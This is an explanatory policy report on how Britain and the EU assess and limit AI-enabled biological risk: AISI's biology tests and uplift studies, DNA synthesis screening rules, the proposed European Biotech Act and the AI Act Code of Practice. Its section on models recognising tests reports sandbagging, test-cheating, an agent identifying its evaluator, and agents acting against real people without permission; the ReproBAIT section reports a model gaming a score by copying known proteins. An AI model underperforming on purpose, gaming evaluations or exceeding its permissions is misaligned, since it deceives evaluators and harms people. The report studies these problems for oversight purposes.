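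As part of the government, AISI is better placed to test models for biological risk than the think tanks that built the Global Risk Index. But it keeps the details of its riskiest tests secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it measures the right things. If it has concentrated on how models could help beginners and the real danger comes from experts, a reassuring result could be misleading.

### From exam questions to laboratory instructions

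In its 2024 test, the institute put more than 600 private, expert-written questions to five publicly available models, according to Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking*. Computers can easily mark multiple-choice answers, but Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen explained in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that open-ended questions give a fuller picture, though they are harder to write and to mark automatically.

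The question "Which bacteria turn milk into yoghurt?" mostly tests recall. A troubleshooting question, such as "I followed these steps and my yoghurt is still runny, so what went wrong?", is closer to what someone making yoghurt needs to know. Even that question might be on a cookery website in the model's training data, which is one reason to keep the questions private.

AISI also tests models on longer tasks. In *Long-Form Tasks* (December 2024), Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink noted that most tests consisted of short questions. They wanted to measure how useful a model would be as a scientific assistant. In the longer tasks, a model writes a protocol, or step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. Two AI models mark the protocol out of 10, and a score below 5 means it leaves out something essential. A yoghurt recipe that left out the live culture would score below 5, however well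 it explained how to heat the milk.

The AI judges may overlook the same mistakes as the models they are marking, so AISI had people try some of the protocols in a real laboratory to see whether the scores were reliable. The details of these trials are secret, but checking a sample in practice is much better than trusting the judges. Even if a protocol is good, a beginner may not be able to follow it, since experienced scientists often fill in missing details without noticing.

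AISI reported the results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which covers models released up to October 2025. The table's percentage scores for the best models are calculated from AISI's baselines and relative results.

| Test | Comparison | Best result | Size of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions | Experts scored 38% | Up to 60% above experts, or about 61% | More than 280 questions |
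| Open-ended chemistry questions | Experts scored 48% | "Quickly catching up" with the biology result | More than 280 questions |
| Advice on failed biology experiments | Experts scored 44% | Almost 90% above experts, or about 83% | Part of the biology question set |
| Advice based on photographs | Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | Above experts for the first time in mid-2025 | 20 attempts at each task |
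| Writing a protocol | 5 out of 10 needed for feasibility | First feasible protocols in late 2024 | Three tasks, normally 10 attempts at each |
| Non-experts writing a protocol with AI | Non-experts with only the internet | 4.7 times the odds of success | Number of people not given in the biology chapter |

The experts' low scores show that the questions were hard, but AISI defined "expert" loosely. It included people with doctorates and professionals it considered equivalent, giving four or more years in biosecurity policy as an example. Someone could have that experience without ever troubleshooting a failed experiment. A comparison between the models and the best specialist in each subject would also be useful.

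The photograph test matters because beginners often don't know how to describe what has gone wrong. They can now show a chatbot a photo of a dish of bacteria and ask what it shows. This brings AI closer to giving the practical advice that Rose expected a beginner to need from a senior colleague.

Models did less well on longer tasks. With web search and biology software, they could find DNA sequences for a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that genetic engineers use, but they struggled to put together a complete design.

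### Studies with people

Testers have to watch people use a model to measure uplift, because a beginner may ask a bad question or misunderstand a good answer. AISI did this in its best-known study, in which non-experts tried to write a protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the AI group as in the internet group (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

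Transformer reported this as "almost five times more likely", but 4.7 is an odds ratio, and odds compare successes with failures. If 10 out of 100 people succeed with the internet alone, the odds are 10 to 90. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives about 34 successes in 100, which is 3.4 times as many. The ends of the confidence interval would give 24 and 47 successes. If half the internet group had succeeded, the same odds ratio would mean about 82 successes in 100, well under twice as many. The effect would be large in either case.

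This study was also about writing. The laboratory work AISI described checked selected protocols written by AI, and it doesn't show that non-experts could carry out their own protocols.

In AISI's separate studies of practical laboratory work, novices who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The model may have helped them, or the most determined novices may have both asked it more questions and taken more care at the bench. AISI says it hopes to publish more of these results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial with 153 novices, did include an internet-only group.

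Safety also limits what these studies can test. Researchers cannot responsibly ask novices to make a dangerous pathogen, so they use a safer task that needs similar skills. They may also have equipment for only one of several possible techniques. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, advises evaluators to state these limitations clearly, because no single study can answer every question about a threat.

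### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that some models could sandbag convincingly when told to, but by December 2025 it had not caught one doing so without instructions. Its methods for detecting sandbagging worked less well on a larger model with a more complicated task, partly because a deliberate mistake can look like an honest one.

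More recent work gives less reason for confidence. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent confined to a closed test environment had named the organisation running the test, inferred the identity of one of its operators and pieced together some of its past research. A model that can identify AISI as its tester has the information it would need to change its behaviour, though this finding doesn't show that the agent did so.

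Models can also cheat to get a higher score. In July AISI reported cheating in all its cyber-security capability tests. In biology, cheating could make a model look more dangerous than it is, while sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) would hide a danger. Testers therefore need to review what the model did as well as its score.

Testing can itself cause harm if a model gets out of its test environment. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in a cyber-security test had acted against real people and organisations without permission. It has since changed its security measures.

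### Who sees the results

AISI gives its findings mainly to the government and the companies, and the companies can then change a model before releasing it. It also tests companies' safeguards against misuse. It has found weaknesses in every system it has examined, although some companies have made their safeguards much stronger. If a company ignores the findings, AISI can tell ministers but cannot stop the release.

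AISI releases much less to the public. In February 2024 the trade association techUK (2024) reported that AISI would not publish its detailed methods or results, to prevent manipulation. A company that knew the questions could train a model to pass, and the details might also help attackers.

That is a good reason to keep questions secret, but it doesn't explain withholding every model's score. The Trends Report combines results and does not rank companies or models. A company can therefore announce that the British government has tested its model, and customers may take this as approval even if the findings were worrying.

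AISI has sometimes published more, as in November and December 2024, when it and its American counterpart released joint reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The first report covered biology, so outsiders could debate the results for a particular model. *Bio risks and broken guardrails*, from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, described them as showing "significant shortcomings". In 2026 AISI published cyber-security results for Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, but nothing similar on how much any of them would help a novice with biology. It had not listed a second Trends Report by late October.

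The delay matters because models improve quickly. According to the first Trends Report, the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The government may therefore have less than a year after a warning about a closed model before a similar one is free to download.

### Can AI copy a biological tool?

AISI's most detailed biology results on 2026 models came out in October. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI coding agents could rebuild AI-enabled biological tools from published descriptions. Some developers of these tools keep their code private or admit only approved users, partly to prevent misuse, but those controls are less effective if someone can get a working copy made for a few dollars.

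The test used three tools. ProteinMPNN suggests a sequence of building blocks for a protein of a given shape, and RFdiffusion3 designs new protein shapes. The third designs molecules. Its code is private, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues withheld its name because of commercial sensitivity. For each tool, agents received the training data and either the summary or the full text of the paper about it. They had 12 hours on one graphics processor, without internet access, to build and train a copy. The table gives the copies' scores as a percentage of the original tool's score, averaged over three attempts with the full paper.

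| Tool | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-2.4T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed molecule designer | 100.7% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| ProteinMPNN | 109.5% | 90.5% | 92.0% | 76.7% |
| RFdiffusion3 | 22.8% | 99.6%, by copying known proteins | 0% | 18.2% |

The average attempt cost between $13 and $31, depending on the tool. Kimi K3 and Qwen are open-weight models, so nobody can recall them.

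Each score covers only one part of what a tool does, and agents could concentrate on that part, so a score above 100% doesn't mean a better tool. The molecule designer's score, for example, measured only whether its molecules were chemically valid, which is a minimal test.

The 99.6% for RFdiffusion3 is the most misleading number in the table, because GPT-5.6 Sol returned shapes from a collection of known ones instead of building a tool for designing proteins. Muthupandiyan and colleagues found this by comparing its output with existing proteins, and concluded that no agent had clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3. But the original training code also scored zero when they ran it for 12 hours on the same processor, so the agents may have needed more time.

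The models may have succeeded with ProteinMPNN partly by recalling its code, which they could have seen in training because the tool was released in 2022. An AI judge found clear or possible signs of recall in 17 of the 24 attempts on ProteinMPNN, compared with 3 of 24 for the unnamed tool. The test covered only three tools, so it can't establish how well agents would copy other software. It also doesn't measure uplift, because it involved no human participants.

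Still, the results matter for the biological tool safeguards that CLTR had urged the government to study, such as reserving some functions for approved users. In the ReproBAIT test, access to the full paper raised the average score on ProteinMPNN only from 84.5% to 92.2%, which suggests that withholding technical details gives limited protection. The agents had the training data, however. Restricting especially sensitive data may work better than withholding a description of the method, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues called for more research on such restrictions. On the same day, AISI reported that removing selected data before training was an effective safeguard for open protein models, though not necessarily a lasting one.

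Muthupandiyan and colleagues also tried to include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in the study, but it refused the task. Refusal is appropriate in a product that anyone can use, but it left a government institute without a result for one of the leading models.

### Biosecurity researchers on the inside

Jonas Sandbrink, the former Oxford researcher, has influenced AISI's work more visibly than most outside advisers influenced the Biological Security Strategy. He co-wrote AISI's method for long tasks and contributed to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which tests some of the ways he had thought chatbots might help beginners.

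The ReproBAIT paper lists Sophie Rose among its AISI authors, presumably the same person who advised CLTR and gave evidence to the Lords. Four of the paper's 11 authors work for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation outside the government. Outside specialists also contribute less visibly, by writing questions and supplying the expert scores.

This gives AISI knowledge that few civil servants have. It also means that people who warned early about AI and biology now help decide how to measure the danger, and they may favour tests of the problems they already expected. Experiments reduce this risk somewhat, since a model can fail a task that its testers thought it would pass. Publishing more of the disappointing results would reduce it further.

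### The money

According to Pinsent Masons, then Chancellor Rachel Reeves pledged £240 million to AISI in the 2025 spending review. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reported that the Budget of 28 October 2026 added £120 million. That is nearly twice the £66 million annual budget AISI had been quoting. The new money is for testing and research and is separate from the £165 million biosecurity initiative.

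It isn't clear how much of the new funding will go to biology. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the announcement mainly to worries about hacking, after OpenAI and Anthropic models caused security incidents during tests. AISI had already promised in August to expand its work on chemistry and biology. Larger laboratory studies with an internet-only group would be a good use of the money, because they would help show how much more a beginner can actually do with AI, which the exam scores don't show.

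## DNA synthesis screening: guidance, standards and proposed law

AISI's tests can show that an AI model gives dangerous help, but it can't stop the model's release. Synthesis screening, the checking of DNA orders and customers, works at a later stage. Chatbots and biological design tools provide only information, so a scientist who wants to try out a new gene usually has to get the DNA made. RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) calls this stage a critical point of control because it is where a digital design becomes physical material.

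A DNA company can screen an order without knowing which AI model the customer used, or whether they used one at all. Screening also applies to designs from open biological tools. It appeals to advisers because people who disagree about AI can agree on it. It would still be useful even if chatbots gave attackers very little help, since the misuse of synthetic DNA was a worry long before ChatGPT.

### The British guidance

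Britain's screening rules are voluntary. DSIT published them in October 2024 as the *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, and they apply to everyone in Britain who sells, buys or makes synthetic DNA or RNA.

Suppose a student orders the gene that makes a jellyfish glow. The company confirms who she is, checks the sequence with software, finds nothing dangerous, and makes the DNA. Another customer, a vaccine laboratory, orders part of a gene from a regulated virus. The software flags the order, so someone at the company asks what the laboratory wants it for and whether it has the necessary permissions. If the answers are satisfactory, the company fills the order and records why. If they aren't, it should refuse and contact the Metropolitan Police.

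| Who | What DSIT asks them to do |
|---|---|
| DNA companies | Verify customers; check sequences; question suspicious orders; keep records for at least three years |
| Resellers | Verify customers; keep the same records |
| Makers of benchtop machines, which let a laboratory produce its own DNA | Sell only to verified users; build screening and user checks into the machine; keep track of changes of owner |
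| Users | Explain who they are and what the DNA is for; keep records of sensitive orders; report when a machine changes hands |

To verify a customer, a company should collect a name, an address, a statement of purpose and at least one further piece of evidence, such as a publication record, a VAT number or the name of the institution's biosafety officer. It should ask the customer to update these details at least every 18 months.

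A "sequence of concern" is one known to help make an organism or toxin harmful. DSIT defines it mainly through existing British lists of regulated pathogens and toxins, and excludes sequences that also occur in unregulated organisms. Without that exclusion, companies would spend much of their time questioning customers about harmless DNA.

The Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 requires laboratories to notify the Home Office before they keep or use listed pathogens and toxins, or harmful DNA from them. Offenders can go to prison for up to five years. DSIT's guidance tells companies to ask for proof of this notification when someone orders DNA covered by the act. But the legal duty falls on the laboratory, and the guidance sets no penalty for companies that don't screen orders.

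UKRI's *Managing risks of research misuse policy*, a joint statement by two public research councils and the Wellcome Trust, directs scientists to the screening guidance but does not make following it a condition of funding.

DSIT commissioned RAND Europe to find out how many users and providers were following the guidance and what was stopping the rest, using a separate questionnaire for each group. In July 2026 the UK Government reported that it had surveyed "stakeholders" and would use the findings to update its approach, but gave no figures. RAND Europe had told companies it would use their answers only to understand trends across the sector and support policy. This is a reason to keep companies anonymous, but the Government could still publish totals. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the voluntary system covers nearly all British orders or only those handled by companies that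 were already careful.

### A possible British law

In the same July report, the government said it aimed to decide within twelve months whether to give the guidance a basis in law. Researchers from CLTR, IBBIS and CSER had asked in June 2023 for a formal commitment to consider regulation. The government made one three years later, though by then the evidence about AI and the EU's position, among other things, had changed.

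By August, ministers seemed to be leaning towards a law. *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*, a Bloomberg story in the Straits Times based on unnamed sources, reported that they were considering new legislation on biological weapons. One option was to amend existing laws to require suppliers to verify that their customers were legitimate and report worrying orders to the authorities. The guidance already recommends something close to this, so the main change would be for companies that don't follow it now.

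Officials quoted by name or position were more cautious. A government spokesperson said only that ministers were "actively weighing at all times what more may be needed", and pointed out that Britain had been the second country to publish screening guidance. Andy Burnham, who had just become Prime Minister, had also decided to disband the government's technology department, which wrote the guidance and commissioned the survey. Another ministry can take over the work, but reorganisations tend to cause delays. The government does not appear to have announced a decision by late November 2026.

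### IBBIS and shared tools

A legal duty to screen is easier to meet if a small company doesn't have to write its own software. IBBIS, Piers Millett's organisation in Geneva, works on this problem. According to IBBIS's *Security and Competitiveness in Biotech*, its projects include:

- Commec, software for screening sequences
- tools and advice for checking customers
- a global map of DNA synthesis
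- international screening standards
- a process for reporting weaknesses in screening

Companies that say they screen orders may do very different things. One may have trained biologists look at every flagged sequence, while another runs a program and ignores most of its warnings. A common standard gives customers and inspectors something to compare them against. DSIT welcomed one such standard, ISO 20688-2, in its guidance and encouraged measurement institutes to support others. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) also recommends that American rules follow ISO standards. If American, British and EU rules all followed the same standards, a company could use one screening procedure in all three markets.

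IBBIS cannot make anyone use its software or follow a standard. Its influence depends on companies adopting the tools and on governments writing the standards into their rules. It therefore has a reason to argue for legislation, which it has done in Brussels and London.

### Screening in the proposed European Biotech Act

EU law does not require synthesis screening either. An opinion article in Euronews (2023) urged the EU to make it mandatory, arguing that governments could use it to address one risk from AI immediately, while broader AI rules took time. The Commission proposed such a requirement on 16 December 2025, as part of a much larger law to help Europe's biotechnology industry compete.

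The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025) is mostly about clinical trials, investment and faster approvals. The Commission says in its explanatory memorandum that easier access to biotechnology increases the potential for misuse. It also objects that screening rules differ between countries and that some countries have none. It gives two economic reasons, that this raises companies' costs and puts some of them at a disadvantage, and one security reason, that it weakens prevention.

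The screening rules are in Chapter VIII, on "biodefence and preventing biotechnology misuse", as the Spanish industry association AseBio (2026) explains. They cover "biotechnology products of concern", and the Commission gives the synthetic DNA of dangerous pathogens as an example. Sellers would have to screen these products and verify who their customers are and why they need the products, according to IQVIA's *The EU's Biotech Act proposal* (2026). The same chapter would also help industry by letting the Commission recognise certain strategic projects.

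The proposal is a regulation, so it would apply directly in every member state without national legislation. The Parliament and the Council have an equal say in it, according to the European Parliament's summary of the file, *European Biotech Act*. EU Reporter names the public health and industry committees as the Parliament's lead committees. The environment committee gave the first opinion, and the early argument was over extra intellectual property rights for some new medicines. Members then proposed many amendments to the draft report by Vytenis Andriukaitis and Wouter Beke. One batch, the European Parliament's *AMENDMENTS*, covers numbers 603 to 857.

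News about "the Biotech Act" can be misleading because the Commission proposed both a regulation, which covers DNA orders, and a directive. EU health ministers agreed a position on the directive in June 2026 (Euronews, *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive*, 2026). The Parliament voted on the directive's rules for genetically modified microbes in November, and negotiations were due to start on 7 December (Save Our Seeds, *GM microbes*, 2026). Neither decision settles the rules on DNA orders.

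The regulation was still a proposal on 7 October, when a committee of Austria's upper house discussed it. All the parties there supported its general aims, but OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026) records that Austria's provinces objected to moving more and more powers to the Commission. Their complaint was about the whole regulation, though a common European screening system would presumably also move some powers there.

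Several groups have tried to influence the result. IBBIS, RAND Europe, Pour Demain and the Pandemic Action Network organised a roundtable at the European Parliament on security and competitiveness in biotechnology. The roundtable's title suggests that its organisers expected members working on a competitiveness law to be more receptive if screening also looked good for business. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) made a submission that included a section on biosecurity but gave more space to manufacturing and medical supplies.

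None of this shows who persuaded the Commission to include screening. RAND Europe published its cost–benefit study in 2026, after the proposal, so the study can't have been the reason, though it could still affect the amendments.

### What screening costs

Companies that screen have to pay for software and staff, and sometimes turn away customers. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, an executive at a company that makes synthetic DNA, gives the industry's case for regulation. Responsible companies accept the expense, but a competitor that skips the checks may win the order. A rule for everyone would remove that advantage. His argument about incentives is a good one, although his company would benefit from the rule, and Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself, among the dangers of American legislation.

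RAND Europe tried to quantify how three approaches would compare with current practice in the EU over ten years. The last column gives the closest real example of each.

| Approach | Who would have to take part | Estimated net benefit per year | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Nobody | €193 million | British guidance |
| Conditional | Researchers with EU grants, and their suppliers | €1.1 billion | US policy of November 2026 |
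| Mandatory | DNA companies and professional users across the EU | €4.6 billion | Proposed Biotech Act |

The costs include checking orders and the value of legitimate research that screening delays, changes or drives out of the EU. The benefits are the expected reductions in harm from accidents and attacks. Under the mandatory approach, the benefits are six times the costs, which implies costs of roughly €0.9 billion a year. Most of the extra benefit comes from covering nearly the whole market, because companies that don't screen make other companies' screening less effective.

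The model uses an assumed cost of €100 to check each flagged order. A company that receives 1,000 orders a week and flags 10 would therefore spend €1,000 a week, or €1 per order received. RAND Europe thinks the true cost could be below €75 per flagged order with better tools, and some companies report paying only $20 to check a customer. The average cost per order will vary between companies, because one that supplies many vaccine laboratories will presumably flag far more orders than one that sells DNA for studying yeast.

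The benefits are much harder to estimate because they depend on rare disasters and on how well screening would prevent them. But if the cost estimate is right, a mandatory system would still break even with a fifth of the estimated benefits. This result is more useful than the €4.6 billion figure, which looks more precise than it can be.

The study's funding included a gift from Sentinel Bio, a charitable fund that is not neutral about biosecurity and also supports work on controlled access to biological models. RAND Europe says it did not set out to advocate one approach. However, it has also run the British government's survey and joined the roundtable for European lawmakers, so British and European officials rely on the same institute for much of their evidence.

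### Foreign suppliers and benchtop machines

A national law doesn't reach companies in other countries, as Bloomberg pointed out about the British plans. Critics have said much the same about the new American policy. The United States announced on 5 November that researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reporting from the journal *Science*). The rules take effect in stages over 340 days. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls the system workable but argues that Congress should extend it beyond federally funded science.

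A commercial form of the objection is that strict rules might send European customers and laboratories elsewhere. RAND Europe replies that DNA is a small part of most research budgets, and that the big international suppliers already face similar expectations in several countries. It found that mandatory screening would do more harm than good only if research shrank or moved abroad much more than it expects. This finding is an indication rather than a forecast, because it depends partly on what people in the industry said they would do.

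Large markets can also influence foreign companies without a treaty. Hopkins argues that if suppliers have to screen orders to sell to American customers, many may screen everywhere. The EU could have a similar effect. Britain is a smaller market, so it makes sense for British officials to align their rules with those of other countries. They held a technical exchange with the EU on screening in the year to July 2026. RAND Europe estimates that wider international adoption would increase the net benefits of the EU's rules by about half, although its main figures don't assume any wider adoption.

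Benchtop machines are a harder problem because they move DNA synthesis from a few companies into many laboratories. Gigi Gronvall, of Johns Hopkins University, worries that the American policy covers only new machines. Manufacturers may offer to replace or buy back old ones, but they don't have to.

Some DNA synthesis machines work only with chemicals from their own manufacturer. DSIT's guidance asks those manufacturers to verify people who buy the chemicals, including people who already owned a machine when the guidance came out. This doesn't help with machines that use ordinary supplies, and manufacturers can ignore the request while the guidance remains voluntary.

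王 reported that Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the American change from voluntary to verified screening, but doubted whether the agency in charge, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would get enough money to do the work in time. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also supported the policy, and expected it to create a great deal of work for universities' biosafety officers. A mandatory British or European system would face the same difficulty, because it would need people to inspect companies, update the lists of dangerous sequences and respond when suppliers report suspicious orders.

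## Writing chemical and biological risk into the EU Code of Practice

The EU has only proposed its screening rules for DNA orders, but its rules for powerful AI models have applied since August 2025. Those rules are in the AI Act, which contains very little about weapons. Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted for the European Commission. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter has to assess whether its most capable models could help someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack.

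### What the AI Act requires

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A supercomputer doing a billion billion operations a second would take nearly four months to do that many. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

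The threshold is fairly easy to check, but it does not measure a model's biological capability. Two models trained with the same amount of computing may differ greatly in how well they can troubleshoot a laboratory experiment.

Article 55 requires the developers of these models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against hacking and theft. Article 55 doesn't mention weapons either.

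Recital 110 of the AI Act lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks among those that "international approaches" have identified, and mentions that AI could lower the barriers to developing, designing, acquiring or using weapons. Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law but do not create duties. The recital's wording is close to a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 countries published in October 2023. American companies had accepted a similar phrase in July 2023, in voluntary commitments to the White House. CBRN risk therefore probably entered the Act through talks between governments and AI companies, and not because a European think tank asked for it.

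CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the Act resembles a product safety law, and that such laws usually depend on technical standards from European standards bodies. Those standards did not exist yet. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* says that the Code serves in their place until they do, and that the Commission and a board of member states have confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance. Following the Code does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the law.

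### From the first draft to the final text

The drafters published three drafts before the final version of 10 July 2025, which came out about ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

| Version | Provisions on systemic risk | Feedback received beforehand | CBRN | Large-scale illegal discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | 17 measures | Nearly 430 submissions | Compulsory | Compulsory |
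| Second draft, December 2024 | 19 commitments | 354 responses | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Third draft, March 2025 | 16 commitments | 336 responses | Compulsory | Optional |
| Final text, July 2025 | 10 commitments | A last round on the third draft | Compulsory | Optional |

Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) required companies to treat six risks as systemic: cyber-attacks, CBRN, loss of control, the use of AI to automate AI research, large-scale manipulation, and discrimination. The final list has four: CBRN, loss of control, cyber-attacks and harmful manipulation. Automated AI research became part of loss of control. CBRN moved from second to first, but the order has no legal effect.

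The definition of CBRN risk changed more than its position. The first draft described "dual-use science risks" that enable weapons attacks, for example through the development, design, acquisition and use of weapons. This is nearly the same list as in recital 110. In the final text, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, made three changes:

- They added accidents, so a company also has to think about an honest researcher whom a model leads into a dangerous mistake.
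- They added the release and distribution of weapons to the stages where AI might help, and included dangerous materials as well as finished weapons.
- They gave two examples of what the risk includes, "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious people and significantly increasing the harm they could do.

The two examples match Sandbrink's distinction between wider access and a higher ceiling. He had published it two years earlier, but by 2025 it was common in the field, so the drafters may not have taken it from him. They did not define "significantly", and much of the procedure depends on how each company interprets that word.

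Because CBRN risk is on the compulsory list, a company can't leave it out of the assessment by studying its model and concluding that the model creates no such systemic risk, as it could for discrimination. The company must also define measurable levels of CBRN risk. For risks outside the list, it may use other criteria if levels are unsuitable.

### The nine drafters

The AI Office appointed a chair and two vice-chairs to each of the three working groups on systemic risk. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which they drafted, says in its opening statement that the office chose them for their expertise, experience and independence, including having no financial interests. Four of the nine had links to British institutions that work on AI risk.

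| Drafter | Working group | Position around the time of appointment | Other relevant links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias Samwald (chair) | Risk assessment | Medical University of Vienna | |
| Marta Ziosi | Risk assessment | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | |
| Alexander Zacherl | Risk assessment | Independent designer | Formerly at the UK institute and DeepMind |
| Yoshua Bengio (chair) | Technical safeguards | Université de Montréal and Mila, an AI institute | Leads the International AI Safety Report |
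| Daniel Privitera | Technical safeguards | KIRA Center, Berlin | A lead writer of Bengio's report |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Technical safeguards | Doctoral researcher at Cambridge | Former adviser to the UK science secretary; helped set up the UK institute |
| Marietje Schaake (chair) | Company governance | Stanford University | Former member of the European Parliament |
| Anka Reuel | Company governance | Doctoral researcher at Stanford | |
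| Markus Anderljung | Company governance | Centre for the Governance of AI | The centre began at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute |

None of them came from CLTR or CSER, and none was mainly a biosecurity specialist, although Samwald works on AI in medicine. People who had helped build Britain's voluntary testing system had a direct part in writing the European rules, while British biosecurity advisers could only submit comments, as any other outside group could.

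The final text has much in common with AISI's approach. For example, testers must guard against models that deliberately underperform, and they should have access to a version with few safeguards. But researchers in American companies and elsewhere had reached similar conclusions, so the overlap doesn't prove that these ideas came from Britain. AISI can also influence the Code after publication through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, of which it is a member. Signatories must consider relevant information from the network if the AI Office has endorsed the network for that purpose.

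### How far the consultations changed the text

Hundreds of organisations commented on the drafts. In their opening statements to the first two drafts, the chairs reported the number of respondents but did not attribute any change to a particular group. The number of responses doesn't show how many people supported an idea or whether the drafters found it persuasive.

The first draft gives a better indication, because it includes boxes of questions the drafters had not yet settled. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues asked what else belonged on the list of systemic risks, but not whether CBRN did. Recital 110 of the AI Act already covered CBRN, so nobody had to lobby for its inclusion, and a biosecurity group that claims credit for it would need to explain what it added to the recital.

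They were more open about method, asking what "high scientific rigour" should mean in practice, and the final text answers some of their questions. Samwald and colleagues define such rigour as results that are accurate within the test, hold outside it, and can be reproduced by other researchers. They also suggest that most evaluations need at least 20 business days. That guidance would have been useful to anyone who has tried to test a model in a hurry, as AISI's staff have. Biosecurity groups may well have asked for such details, but testing companies and academics in other fields may have too.

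The drafters asked whether a standard for severity levels was already emerging. The question was never properly answered, and the final text contains no common scale for CBRN risk.

Some of the changes gave companies more freedom. The first draft suggested checking a model during training at regular milestones, such as every fourfold increase in the computation used, but the final text lets companies choose their own trigger points. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the planned performance indicators, some of them numerical, and told readers not to expect any in the final version.

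The chairs gave AI companies one clear advantage in the consultation by holding special workshops for them, in addition to the meetings and surveys open to other participants. ANSA (2025), the Italian news agency, reported protests that large technology companies had pressed the drafters to weaken the text. The workshops were reasonable, since the drafters needed to know what companies could do. But because of them, a change that favoured companies is easier to trace to a likely source than a change that a biosecurity group wanted.

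### An invented model goes through the procedure

Suppose a company called Lakeside has trained a chatbot, Heron, with 3 × 10^25 operations. It wants to sell Heron in the EU and has signed the Code.

After telling the Commission that Heron is over the threshold, Lakeside has four weeks to approve a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it manages risk. It must also approve the framework at least two weeks before release. The framework sets out Lakeside's risk levels, the safeguards each level requires, and an estimate of when a future model will reach the next level. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy.

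**Identifying the risk.** Lakeside has to assess CBRN risk even though it designed Heron to help people plan holidays and nobody there has thought much about biology.

**Building scenarios.** Lakeside writes down how harm might happen. In one scenario, a person with no training asks Heron to explain why an experiment failed. In another, a trained scientist connects Heron to specialised biological software. The Code calls for an appropriate number of scenarios but does not specify how many.

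**Evaluating the model.** Lakeside's staff review published research and then test Heron. They may use question sets, attempts to get round its safeguards, or uplift studies. They must draw out Heron's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the scenarios could. Suppose that in an uplift study they give 200 novices a harmless laboratory task. Of the 100 with only the internet, 20 succeed, and of the 100 who also have Heron, 28 succeed, so Heron has raised the success rate by a factor of 1.4.

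Qualified outsiders must test Heron too. Lakeside can go without them if it searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still fails to appoint anyone, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Lakeside also does not need outside testers if Heron is at least as safe as a suitable older model.

**Estimating the risk.** Lakeside traces how Heron's help could lead to an attack, then estimates how likely the attack is and how bad it would be. It can give these estimates as numbers or in words such as "unlikely" and "high". A company that cannot calculate the probability of a biological attack can therefore still complete this step, though its estimate may not be very informative.

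**Deciding whether the risk is acceptable.** Lakeside's framework had defined Level 2 as an uplift factor of 1.5 or more on this kind of task. Heron scored 1.4, but the Code requires a safety margin because tests often underestimate what a model can do, and Lakeside had decided to treat anything above 1.3 as Level 2. Heron therefore needs the Level 2 safeguards before Lakeside can release it.

To reduce the risk, Lakeside removes some material from Heron's training data, trains the model to refuse certain requests, and adds a filter that checks its answers. It could also have limited some functions to approved users. The safeguards have to suit the way Lakeside releases the model. If it planned to let people download Heron, a filter on its own servers would do nothing, because users could run the model without it.

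It must also protect Heron from theft. At a minimum, its defences should be designed to withstand a group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and a budget of up to €1 million.

Lakeside then repeats the assessment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a company has to repeat this process until every risk is acceptable. In the second study, 21 of the 100 novices with Heron succeed, and testers fail to defeat the filter. Lakeside decides to go ahead.

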